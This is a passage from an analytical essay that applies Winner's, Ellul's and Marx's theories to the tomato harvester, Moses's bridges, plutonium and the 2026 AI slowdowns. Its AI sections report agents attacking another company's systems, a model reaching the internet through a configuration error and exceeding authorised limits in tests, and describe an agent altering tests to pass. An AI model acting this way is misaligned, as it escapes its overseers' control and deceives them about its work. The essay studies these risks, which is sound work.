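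According to Winner's essay, the tomato harvester cost more than $50,000 and saved growers about $5 to $7 a ton. If a grower pays off $50,000 over five years, leaving aside interest and repairs, the machine costs him $1 a ton if he harvests 10,000 tons a year, but $10 a ton, more than it saves, if he harvests 1,000. The number of tomato growers in California fell by 85 per cent, from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the crop grew. Some of those who stopped growing tomatoes presumably switched to other crops. Small farms were also disappearing all over the United States, but the total number of American farms fell by only about 30 per cent in those years.

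Winner also gives an estimate that the machine had eliminated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Hand-pickers lost their jobs first, then many of the workers who rode the harvesters and sorted the fruit. Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* reports that electronic sorters replaced 5,000 farmworkers in the 1976 harvest, and that those who found work had to accept 25 cents an hour less. An engineer at the university's Davis campus had been the first to put such a sorter on farm machinery. In August 1976, 250 unemployed tomato workers picketed the campus.

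### Who gained, and who planned it

Winner knew of nobody who claimed that the harvester was the result of a plot. He cites William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy and cleared the inventors of any wish to concentrate the industry in fewer hands. He argues that research, invention and corporate profit had long reinforced one another. For example, a large grower might bring his problems to the university, and a solution that suited large farms would leave him with more money and influence when the next problem came up. Winner compares this to a deck of cards "stacked long in advance to favor certain social interests".

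This is a stronger form of the class-power view because it doesn't need every employer to be as calculating as James Nasmyth was with his machine tools. A class can benefit without a plan if researchers already consider its problems the important ones. But most tomato growers did not benefit. About 3,400 of the 4,000 stopped growing tomatoes, much as competition had closed many of the cotton mills Marx described. The gains went to the large growers who remained, and perhaps to canners and shoppers.

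The timing also favours Marx over Ellul. Marx had said that an owner may leave a labour-saving machine unused where wages are low enough. Growers could buy a harvester at the start of the 1960s, but in 1963 machines picked less than 2 per cent of the crop. Most of the pickers were low-paid Mexicans on temporary contracts under a government scheme called the bracero programme. Unions and churches campaigned against the scheme, and it ended in December 1964. Ending it was meant partly to protect American farmworkers, but it gave growers a strong reason to replace them with machines. By 1968 machines were picking about 95 per cent of the crop. Cheap labour does not explain the whole delay, because the early harvesters also worked badly.

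Technological drift describes much of this history well. Breeders, engineers, growers and members of Congress each had their own reasons, and none of them chose an industry of 600 growers. Drift does less to explain why the workers got nothing. In 1970 the economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler estimated that the people who gained from the research could have compensated the displaced workers and still been better off. Nothing about the machine prevented compensation, but federal law did not give farmworkers the bargaining rights that factory workers had, so they had little means of making anyone pay. Class seems to explain why the losses fell on workers better than it explains why engineers built the harvester.

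It is less clear that a change of owners would have helped. The state of California already owned the university that developed the machine. A cooperative of small growers could have shared a harvester, which might have saved many farms, but the cooperative would not have needed the pickers either.

### Ten years in court

In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project and a number of farmworkers sued the university over its emphasis on labour-saving machinery, the Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research* reports. They argued that it was spending public money to help a few large businesses. The university replied that accepting their argument would mean giving up all research with any practical use. At about the same time, the federal agriculture secretary, Bob Bergland, said his department would not generally pay for research whose main effect was to replace willing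 workers with machines. So a government could refuse to fund such work, but Bergland left office in January 1981, by which time machines had been picking nearly all the state's canning tomatoes for more than a decade.

In 1987 a trial judge ruled against the university under the Hatch Act, an 1887 law that provides federal money for agricultural research. The university's lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that scientists needed leeway, because "otherwise, research becomes politicized". *Setback for Research*, an editorial in the same paper, said the farmworkers' anger was understandable but pointed out that nobody had proved a conflict of interest or a bias towards big business. In *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California* (1989), the California Court of Appeal reversed the judgment, so the university did not have to set up a procedure to ensure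 that Hatch Act research gave primary consideration to small family farmers.

Winner thinks the research was political long before lawyers got involved, and his argument does not require anyone to have been prejudiced. That makes the argument hard to use in court, where someone usually has to have broken a rule.

### McCormick's moulding machines

Winner's example of an employer who did have a plan is Cyrus McCormick II, whose family firm made reaping machines in Chicago. In the 1880s, during a dispute with the union of skilled iron moulders, he spent about $500,000 on new and largely untested moulding machines that unskilled men could run. According to the historian Robert Ozanne, whom Winner follows, the machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and McCormick gave them up after three years, by which time the union was gone.

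Ellul can't easily say that the more efficient method won. But McCormick did not know beforehand that the machines would be so poor, so the episode does not show that he would knowingly have paid more to get rid of the union. The new arrangement of power also did not depend on the machines for long, since the moulders did not regain their position when he stopped using them.

### Did Moses build the bridges low to keep people out?

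Winner's most famous example is also his weakest. Robert Moses built parks, bridges and roads around New York from the 1920s. Winner says Moses deliberately built some 200 low overpasses on Long Island to keep buses off his parkways. This would have made it harder for poor and black New Yorkers, who often had no car, to reach Jones Beach, the large public park he had built on the coast.

The story comes from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974). The German sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, found that Caro had based it on two interviews. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who said Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a planner who had not heard this from Moses but inferred it decades later, after measuring a bridge and finding it was 11 feet high at the kerb.

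American engineers also gave Joerges two ordinary explanations. The parkways were closed to commercial traffic, including buses, anyway, and higher bridges would have cost considerably more. People could reach the beaches by other roads. *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (Woolgar and Cooper, 1999) printed a bus timetable for Jones Beach. An opinion piece from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, mentions daily services from Flushing in the summer of 1937. The buses show that people without cars could get to the beach, but not that the journey was as quick as by parkway.

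Later measurements have weakened Joerges's argument that Moses was following normal practice. History News Network's *Fact Check*, which reprints parts of a *Washington Post* article, describes the work of Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning who had doubted Caro's story. In 2017 he compared 20 bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. Moses's were substantially lower, and Campanella concluded that Shapiro had been right. The historian Kenneth Jackson still thinks Caro was wrong, because the landscape architect in charge of the bridges said their height was due to cost. Measurements alone can't show why the bridges were low, since a builder might build low either to save money or to keep buses out.

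The Manhattan Institute piece adds that most of the people a low bridge would have excluded at the time were white workers. That weakens the racial version of the story but would fit a Marxist one. So would a claim by the writer Robert Fitch, which Joerges mentions, that Moses merely built what the corporate-backed Regional Plan Association had set out in its 1929 plan for New York. But Moses began the Long Island parkways in 1924, so that plan is a doubtful source for their bridges.

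Woolgar and Cooper thought nobody would ever settle the matter and called the story an urban legend. Joerges replied in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999) that he had not been trying to establish what Moses intended, and he predicted that people would cite the story less. In 2021 Pete Buttigieg, the US transport secretary, repeated it in public, which is why the *Washington Post* checked it.

### What is left without the bridges

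Joerges calls the bridges the only immediately plausible case Winner offers of someone building a social aim into a design. McCormick had such an aim, but he bought his machines rather than designing them. If the bridge story is false, Winner loses his best example of deliberate design, but he keeps his argument about the harvester, which doesn't require a hostile designer. Neither does his example of public buildings, which shut out people in wheelchairs for generations, mostly because architects had not thought about them. In 1990 an American law required many owners to make their buildings accessible, much as Congress had once required safer steamboat boilers.

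Joerges thinks more generally that power is in the rules about who may use a thing and hardly ever in its shape, an objection that would apply to the harvester too. On Long Island, the rule against buses would have kept them off the parkways even if the bridges had been high. He is right that Winner's examples depend on such rules, since the harvester would have ruined fewer growers if they had been able to share it. But bridges are harder to change than rules. If the state had lifted the ban, tall buses still would not have fitted under the bridges. According to Caro, Shapiro recalled Moses saying that legislation can always be changed, but that it is very hard to tear down a bridge once it is up.

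The essay brings Winner closer to the Marxists. In *Autonomous Technology* he had argued that any class in control would have to take roughly the same steps, whereas here he describes machines that favour one class. But he also denies that identifying the powerful people behind a technology explains everything important about it. He did not see himself as choosing between theories of history. "My point is not explanatory, it is about political choices," he told Joerges in an interview.

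### Does plutonium need a police state?

Winner's claim about authority is harder to combine with the class-power view. The strong version is that people cannot run certain technologies without a particular kind of authority, as Engels said of the cotton mill. The weaker version is that a technology suits that kind of authority, but people could organise it differently. Winner also asks whether the authority stays inside the plant or spreads to the rest of society.

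Winner thinks the atomic bomb fits the strong form, because any state that has one needs a strict chain of command to control it. Solar power fits the weaker form. Its supporters said it suited local democracy because households and towns could run their own equipment, but large companies can also own solar panels, and many now do.

Nuclear power is harder to classify. A reactor needs trained operators who follow strict procedures, but so does an airliner, and few people think airliners threaten democracy. Winner worries more about plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and can be extracted and reused. Thieves might try to make a bomb from it. Winner cites a legal study by Russell Ayres, who expected governments to respond with background checks, informers and wiretaps. If a large amount went missing, they might search homes across the country, and judges would find it hard to object. Winner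 admits that none of these measures is absolutely required, since people built the system and could give it up. But he expects officials to find them reasonable once nuclear plants are running.

President Carter indefinitely postponed commercial plutonium recycling in the United States in 1977, but France has recycled plutonium for decades. French plutonium travels under armed guard and officials keep the details secret, but France still has elections and independent courts. So plutonium seems to require guards and some secrecy, but it is at most compatible with a police state. As far as the public record shows, nobody has stolen enough to make a bomb, so we do not know how French judges would treat the searches Ayres feared.

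A workers' government that recycled plutonium would need guards too. Ownership could still affect whether a country builds reactors, but a country can stop using them without changing who owns them. Germany closed its last three in April 2023 under an ordinary coalition government, and it still has to guard the waste.

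## The attempts to slow AI in 2026: who could stop, and who did

Germany closed its last reactors decades after engineers had worked out how to build them. Stopping is harder while people are still developing a technology, because anyone who stops has to worry that somebody else will finish it. In 2026 the companies that make the most capable AI systems said they wanted to slow down, and some briefly did.

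Winner would not have expected even that much. In *Autonomous Technology* he calls a slowdown or moratorium on research "unthinkable at present". He mentions one exception, the biologists' halt of 1974–75, which he says was predictably short-lived.

### The biologists' pause

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. Researchers had just learned to join DNA from different organisms. Berg's group feared that bacteria engineered to resist antibiotics or to carry genes from cancer-causing viruses might escape. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the moratorium. It ended in February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety rules.

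Winner says the scientists decided that existing safeguards were adequate, but at Asilomar they drew up new ones. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, which biologists first had to breed. The scientists also agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than people had feared. One way to slow a technology, according to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, is to halt a category of work until people can be confident it is safe. The biologists did this, and their pause was short partly because it worked.

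According to Winner, people at the meetings often said that high school students and unscrupulous researchers would soon be able to do such experiments. He adds that nobody wins a Nobel Prize by suppressing fruitful research. Berg had put off one of his own experiments and still won one in 1980. But the biologists were delaying their work by only a few months, and hardly any companies were involved yet.

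In the 1970s, however, the Soviet government secretly began using the new genetics to develop biological weapons, despite having signed a treaty banning them. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 and did not go back to them. American officials knew little about the Soviet programme at the time, so we can't tell whether they would have kept to that decision if they had known more.

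### From February to December

Two San Francisco companies, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, train their AI models in stages. Pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, gives a model its basic abilities by training it on an enormous amount of data. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the company's software rewards successful attempts.

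In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that they wanted the means to slow down later and weren't asking anyone to do so now.

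OpenAI slowed down after its AI agents attacked another company's systems in July. It paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology writer M. G. Siegler (2026) compared the industry that month to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake. He noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

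On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly, though he did not propose halting training. He said that AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the July attack had shown what badly controlled agents might do once they were more capable. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

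*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he also thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back releases instead. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and mentioned that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security. President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Later that month, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

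OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a model in training had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in tests. By late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

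Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei announced this on 30 November. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller experiments continued, and Amodei said the delay would last longer if security had not improved enough by January.

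### Did they have to continue?

Ellul would have noticed how many people in charge of AI said that they could not stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Only the claim that it is infeasible supports Ellul. Amodei wants the medical and scientific benefits of AI, thinks it can be made safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Because he does not want to stop, his claim is weak evidence that he could not.

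OpenAI's September pause is better evidence for Ellul. The company had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its closed research systems, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed training. As with the kitchen disposal units, engineers were treating the effects. But OpenAI also dealt with a cause. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access.

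One of Anthropic's new rules is harder for Ellul to explain. He thought that people take up the more efficient method as soon as they can measure the difference. Anthropic expects its newest model to be its best research tool, but for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it plans not to use that model for research meant to make future models more capable.

Ellul could answer, as he usually does, that a two-week pause makes no difference to the general advance of technology, but he could say the same about a five-year pause.

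Amodei's view is nearly the opposite of Ellul's. He writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it. He had business reasons to say so, since customers and recruits may prefer a company that claims to be careful. But he also backed the claim with a decision that delayed his next product.

### What the owners had at stake

Someone who holds the class-power view can name the people who made these decisions. Altman, Amodei and a few colleagues chose what to stop, for how long, and when they had done enough, and no legislature voted on the pauses.

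They also had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in what UA.News calls the largest initial share sale in history. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in September, that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf thinks nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technology "bends toward money" and regulation can change what is profitable. He agrees with Amodei about the danger of commercial competition, and concludes that the industry should not police itself. A leading company has an interest in a general slowdown, which could help it stay ahead.

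*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, adds that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, since only the company knew the original date. The products it had to sell that autumn arrived on time. It released one model ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more ten days before the share sale. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning that newspapers reported the delay. Index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay, but investors were evidently not alarmed.

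The same post contains the best evidence that the delay was more than publicity. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, listing it among the risks to investors in the prospectus for the share sale, where a false statement could have brought lawsuits. Amodei also said that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June and had probably lost much of its lead as a result.

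Altman seems to have given up less than he first appeared to. On the day he endorsed Amodei's essay, he said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public that year because of safety concerns. But IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* also reports that his finance chief had told employees a month earlier that the company could go public as early as 2027.

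Amodei's support for regulation fits the class-power view less well. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed a law that would let regulators block the training, release or internal use of a dangerous model. He may expect to influence the rules, or expect them to hurt his rivals more, but that is a guess.

The employees' statement does not fit neatly either. People who work for wages asked for a slower pace, but the signatories included a chief scientist and a company founder. Employees of AI companies also often own shares, so they may lose money if development slows.

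### Who the left thinks is driving

In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders released a 12-minute video called "AI could wipe out the working class". He warned that automation might destroy about 100 million American jobs in ten years, a figure his staff produced with help from ChatGPT. He wanted a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, higher taxes on the wealthy, and public health insurance that did not depend on having a job.

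In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary criticises the video. He thinks Senator Sanders treats AI as a force from outside society, to which people can only adapt, and wonders whether he suffers from what Marxists call false consciousness. Zachary wants people to decide what AI is for, and thinks that calling for "guardrails" concedes too much.

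This is only half fair. Sanders begins by saying everybody agrees that AI will transform the world, which leaves little room for deciding otherwise. But he also asks who will benefit, and says that new technology should not "just further enrich a small number of multi-billionaires". Like Marx, he objects to how capital uses machines, not to the machines themselves. The shorter working week he proposes has the same purpose as the Factory Acts. In December 2025 he went further and called for a moratorium on building data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI companies depend on. He would have had no reason to propose this if he thought nobody could stop AI.

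Zachary recommends going back to Winner. In an essay from about 2001, Winner complained that scholars had become good at reconstructing past choices about technology, while most other people still believed they could only scramble to keep up. He thought the scholars' theories were "distinctly impotent" for present decisions. The complaint applies to some arguments about AI. Perhaps engineers could have developed it differently, but a senator who accepts that still has to work out how to make them do so now.

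The journalist Karen Hao focuses more on the people who made the choices. In *Empire of AI* (2025) she argues that OpenAI's leaders chose to pursue ever larger models when researchers had other approaches available, and that the rest of the industry followed because they succeeded. This supports the claim that people chose the direction. It is weaker evidence that private ownership explains the choice, because OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to be free from the need to make money for investors. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, mainly because it needed more computing power than donations would buy. New owners who wanted to build the same models would also have had to find the money.

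### What rivals allow

Amodei's request for a law has a precedent in *Capital*. In 1863 the owners of 26 potteries in Staffordshire, including the Wedgwood firm, petitioned for legislation on child labour. They deplored conditions in their own works but said no agreement among manufacturers could prevent them. Marx quotes the petition in a footnote as evidence that competition compels the individual owner. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries the next year.

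Amodei reasons similarly. He says voluntary measures are not enough, because one company that refuses to comply could endanger everyone. Companies can't easily agree to stop either, since some kinds of coordination between competitors may be illegal without the government's support. The employees' statement and Anthropic's February policy also describe how a company that stopped alone would fall behind.

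Yet OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work on their own, and neither went out of business. This counts against a strict version of impersonal domination but is compatible with a looser one. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and Anthropic planned to wait at least six weeks, while the leading companies were a few months apart. A mill owner could also have waited a few weeks to buy new spinning mules. The leaders seem to have had some time to spare despite the competition. Meta's delay is harder to explain this way, because Meta was not leading. But delaying a release sets a company back less than stopping research, since the company can keep improving the model.

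Competition between states makes AI harder to slow, because Congress can't pass laws for Chinese companies. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a government can repress its own people without threatening other countries. That is true, but American and Chinese officials might still fear a rival with better weapons, whatever its form of government.

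How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow that work. They learn from the answers of American models, from published research, and from methods that others have already tested. If this help saves them six months, and American companies hold back each new model for six months, Chinese companies have to wait longer for something to copy, and the gap may hardly change. Slowing research itself would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it.

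If this is right, "somebody else will do it" is a weaker argument than it sounds, because the others are partly relying on the leader to do it first. Zachary makes a related point about Albert Einstein's letter of August 1939, which warned President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. He says such a warning can start the race that people fear, and Germany never made a sustained effort to build the bomb. The comparison has limits, since Chinese companies plainly are trying to build better AI.

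Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the necessary slowdown would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If a deal failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. On ChinaTalk's figures, the United States might manage about a year by itself, but not the many years Lifland thinks are needed.

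A change of owners would remove only some of these pressures. A publicly owned American laboratory would have no shares to sell, but its government would still be competing with China. Private owners also disagree about what this rivalry requires. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes them, has opposed him on China all year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The American and Chinese governments have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is far less than the treaty that scrapped the cruise missiles.

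Parekh expects the argument over American rules to move to Congress in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. They would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The debate may also show how far the companies meant what they said. If competition was keeping them from slowing down, they should welcome a law that slows all of them equally, even one they did not write.

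## AI systems that escape control: what Ellul and Winner did and did not anticipate

In 2026 AI agents took actions that their makers had not authorised. These incidents concern loss of control of an AI system, whereas Ellul and Winner wrote mainly about systemic loss of control, in which a society cannot direct its technology. Both also considered machines with aims of their own, but Ellul found the idea childish and Winner mostly treated it as a way of talking about something else.

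### Ellul on computers

In *The Technological System*, Ellul calls it "infantile anthropocentrism" to speak of a machine that lives and thinks, or even reproduces itself. He was responding to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked out in theory how an automaton could build a copy of itself. Ellul replied that in von Neumann's description, somebody always supplies the instructions and brings the automata together. He thought a computer could solve problems people had defined for it, but could not respond well to events its programmer had not foreseen.

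Some of Ellul's evidence dated quickly. He relied on writers who called machine translation a complete flop, and he treated chess-playing machines as fanciful. He also said that computers had proved only theorems that mathematicians already knew. That was wrong by 1976, the year before his book came out in French, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than a century.

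A bigger problem is that Ellul assumed programmers would always write down in advance what the machine was to do. Developers of current AI systems train them instead, and nobody writes the rules that result. Suppose the developers reward an agent whenever a program it writes passes certain tests. They want good programs, but an agent that finds a way to alter the tests will score just as well. The agent doesn't need feelings or a wish to rebel to do this, so Ellul's ridicule of computers that feel affection is irrelevant here. The developers still give the instructions, but they have asked for something slightly different from what they wanted.

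Ellul was more interested in what computers do together than in what each does alone. He called the computer an enigma, because experts could not agree on whether it would cause unemployment or whether it would centralize power. But he was sure that computers connect technical activities that used to grow separately. For example, computers pass information between an airline's bookings, its aircraft and the control centers on the ground, so that each can adjust to the others all day. He compared the whole network to a nervous system. No person had ever done the job of connecting these activities, so he saw no rivalry between people and computers, and he called the idea of robots as servants or rebels "a bunch of fancies".

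This part of his account has lasted better. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales. The programs produced a result that nobody wanted without departing from their instructions. But people could still correct the system afterwards, and regulators soon introduced automatic trading halts for individual shares whose prices move too fast.

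### Winner's Frankenstein

Winner took stories about living machines more seriously than Ellul did. He thought little of films such as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which a computer takes over the American and Soviet defences. But he thought the best stories described a real experience, in which people put their own abilities into machines and then encounter those abilities as something foreign. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, engineers record the movements of a machinist called Rudy Hertz on tape, and he is proud that they chose him, although the tape replaces him. Vonnegut had worked in publicity for General Electric at Schenectady, where engineers were developing this technique, known as record-playback.

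Winner also discusses E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", a 1909 story that he misdates to the late 1920s. People live underground and depend on a Machine for everything. The one rebel, Kuno, says that "if it could work without us, it would let us die." In the end the Machine breaks down, and the people die because they cannot live without it. The story is about dependence, which was Winner's subject too.

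In his chapter on complexity, Winner argues that people understand less and less about the systems that support them, which makes it hard to steer the systems or to blame anyone when they go wrong. In 1966 American analysts found that the air force could count the bridges it had bombed in North Vietnam, but had no good way of telling whether the bombing was helping to win the war. In his most dramatic example, from 1 August 1914, the Kaiser wanted to stop his armies from attacking in the west, but General von Moltke told him this was impossible because the railway timetables had taken a year to prepare. Winner admits there is evidence that the plan could have been halted. If so, the general's advice stopped the Kaiser more than the trains did, and the example shows how useful it is for an official to be able to say that the system leaves no choice.

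A short passage in the same chapter comes much closer to present fears. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had written that a programmer might set up an evolving program without understanding its limits. The programmer would then not deserve full credit or responsibility for what it did. Winner asks what would stop such a program "from developing a lethal edge", and answers that the programmer certainly would not. Winner saw the danger in 1977, but he used it to make a point about responsibility before turning to the training of ethical engineers.

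Winner's last chapter discusses Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. In the novel, unlike in the films, the creature is harmless at first. Victor Frankenstein panics at his own success and runs away, leaving it to find its way in a world that is terrified of it. Two years later it tracks him down and tells him what he owes it. Winner thinks modern societies treat their inventions the same way, as things "created but not in a context of sufficient care".

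Winner's use of Frankenstein is a metaphor when applied to cars or power stations. Another part of the story he retells may be more useful for thinking about AI. The creature promises to leave human beings alone if Victor makes it a companion. Victor starts work, then realises that the companion will not have agreed to the bargain and may refuse to keep it. He also fears that the two might have children who would threaten the human race, so he destroys her. Unlike a supertanker, the creature has aims, makes promises and could multiply. If Victor had taken more care of the first creature, he might have prevented the murders that followed, but he still would not have known what the second one would want.

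Winner concludes that technology is a kind of legislation, because it sets the terms on which people live. He thinks regulators worry about risks, costs and who should pay, and overlook the larger effects of using a technology at all. For example, an inspector might check that a benefits office's AI system makes few mistakes and never ask whether anyone there could still decide a claim without it. Winner suggests preferring technologies that non-experts can understand, that are easy to change and that do not make their users dependent. Today's large models fail the first test badly, since even their developers cannot fully explain the models' answers.

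Winner also proposes epistemological Luddism. People would agree to disconnect a system for a while, without smashing anything, and study what they missed and what they did not. The 2026 pauses mainly held up new models while customers went on using the old ones, so they were not experiments of this kind. A hospital that turned off its AI system for a week would learn more about its dependence on it. But the method assumes that somebody can still turn the system off, and people who fear a rogue AI doubt that.

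### Is technology out of control already?

The fear that machines will defy their makers is older than Ellul's book on technique. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) quotes Norbert Wiener's 1949 warning that machines able to learn might become independent and that "the genii in the bottle will not willingly go back". In 1960 Wiener added that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He anticipated present fears much more directly than Ellul or Winner did.

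Heystee nevertheless thinks the people who hold these fears, above all the philosopher Nick Bostrom, can learn from Ellul. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue a badly chosen goal at their expense. In his best-known example, a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into a paperclip factory. Heystee replies that the future Bostrom fears is already here, because society now pursues efficiency instead of the ends that people choose for themselves.

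According to Heystee, Bostrom makes three mistakes. He looks for the danger in an identifiable machine, when it is spread throughout society. He also assumes that people can redirect the development of AI and believes that they are still in control.

Heystee's argument depends on the meaning of "out of control", which changes during the article. Heystee first defines it as acting against human interests or purposes, with no obvious way to correct this. Later the article says technique should not be called "rogue", because it shapes people's interests to fit it rather than opposing them. Technique is then out of control only in the sense that it is "not subordinate to human purposes". This is a much weaker condition. The English language also meets it, because nobody directs how the language changes, and few people consider that a threat.

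Bostrom has yet another meaning in mind, the loss of control of a particular AI system. Because these meanings differ, Heystee cannot show that the future Bostrom warns of has already arrived, only that Bostrom neglects another problem. Heystee partly accepts this at the end, granting that a rogue AI may threaten humanity but saying that the warnings should not distract people from the present.

The second objection is the most useful, although Heystee supports it with Ellul's mistaken claim that nuclear energy had to come after the bomb. Bostrom advises people to build AI carefully, but if companies and governments cannot slow down, they may not follow his advice even if they agree with it. A society that has lost control over technology could therefore build a machine that nobody can control. Ellul's theory does not predict a rogue AI, but it offers a reason why people might build one while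 believing it to be dangerous. Heystee notes that the Center for AI Safety, an American group that warns about rogue AI, expects something similar. The center, however, attributes this to companies and armies racing one another, which is closer to impersonal domination than to Ellul's pull of the most efficient method.

### When institutions no longer need people

Some researchers who worry about AI now describe a danger much closer to the one Ellul described. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI system seizing power or any sudden leap in what AI can do. Each system might do exactly what its users ask while society as a whole moves away from what people want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate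 category, because no single system or event causes it, and concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen outside the laboratory, in how society adopts AI and provides for people.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people as well as they do partly because of voting, strikes and boycotts, but also, less visibly, because institutions need people. About 60 per cent of American national income pays for labour, and consumers, who mostly live on what they earn, account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey him.

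AI could remove these needs one at a time. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI workers can undercut a firm that does not. People lose power as customers as their wages disappear. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and if machines do the policing, there are no officers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. The state could pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that had stopped needing them. In the paper's simple model, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before machines can do every job, so if the model is right, workers may feel safest shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

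Winner had come close to this argument. The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought a society could manage without anyone understanding all of it, because groups looking after their own interests would bargain and make small changes. Winner asked why so many separate bargains should add up to something good, and what would happen if they stopped doing so. One possible answer, from Kulveit and colleagues, is that the bargains worked tolerably well because each side needed the other. They do not present this as a reply to Winner, and their analysis of the economy, culture and the state cites Marshall McLuhan on media but neither Ellul nor Winner.

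They add to Ellul's and Winner's accounts the possibility that the system could do without people. In Ellul's technical society, a great deal of effort goes into fitting people in through schools, propaganda and entertainment, because the system still needs them. The spinners in Lancashire and the lathe operators at Lynn kept some power because they, too, were still needed. Kuno's remark about the Machine describes the new situation better than anything in Ellul's theory.

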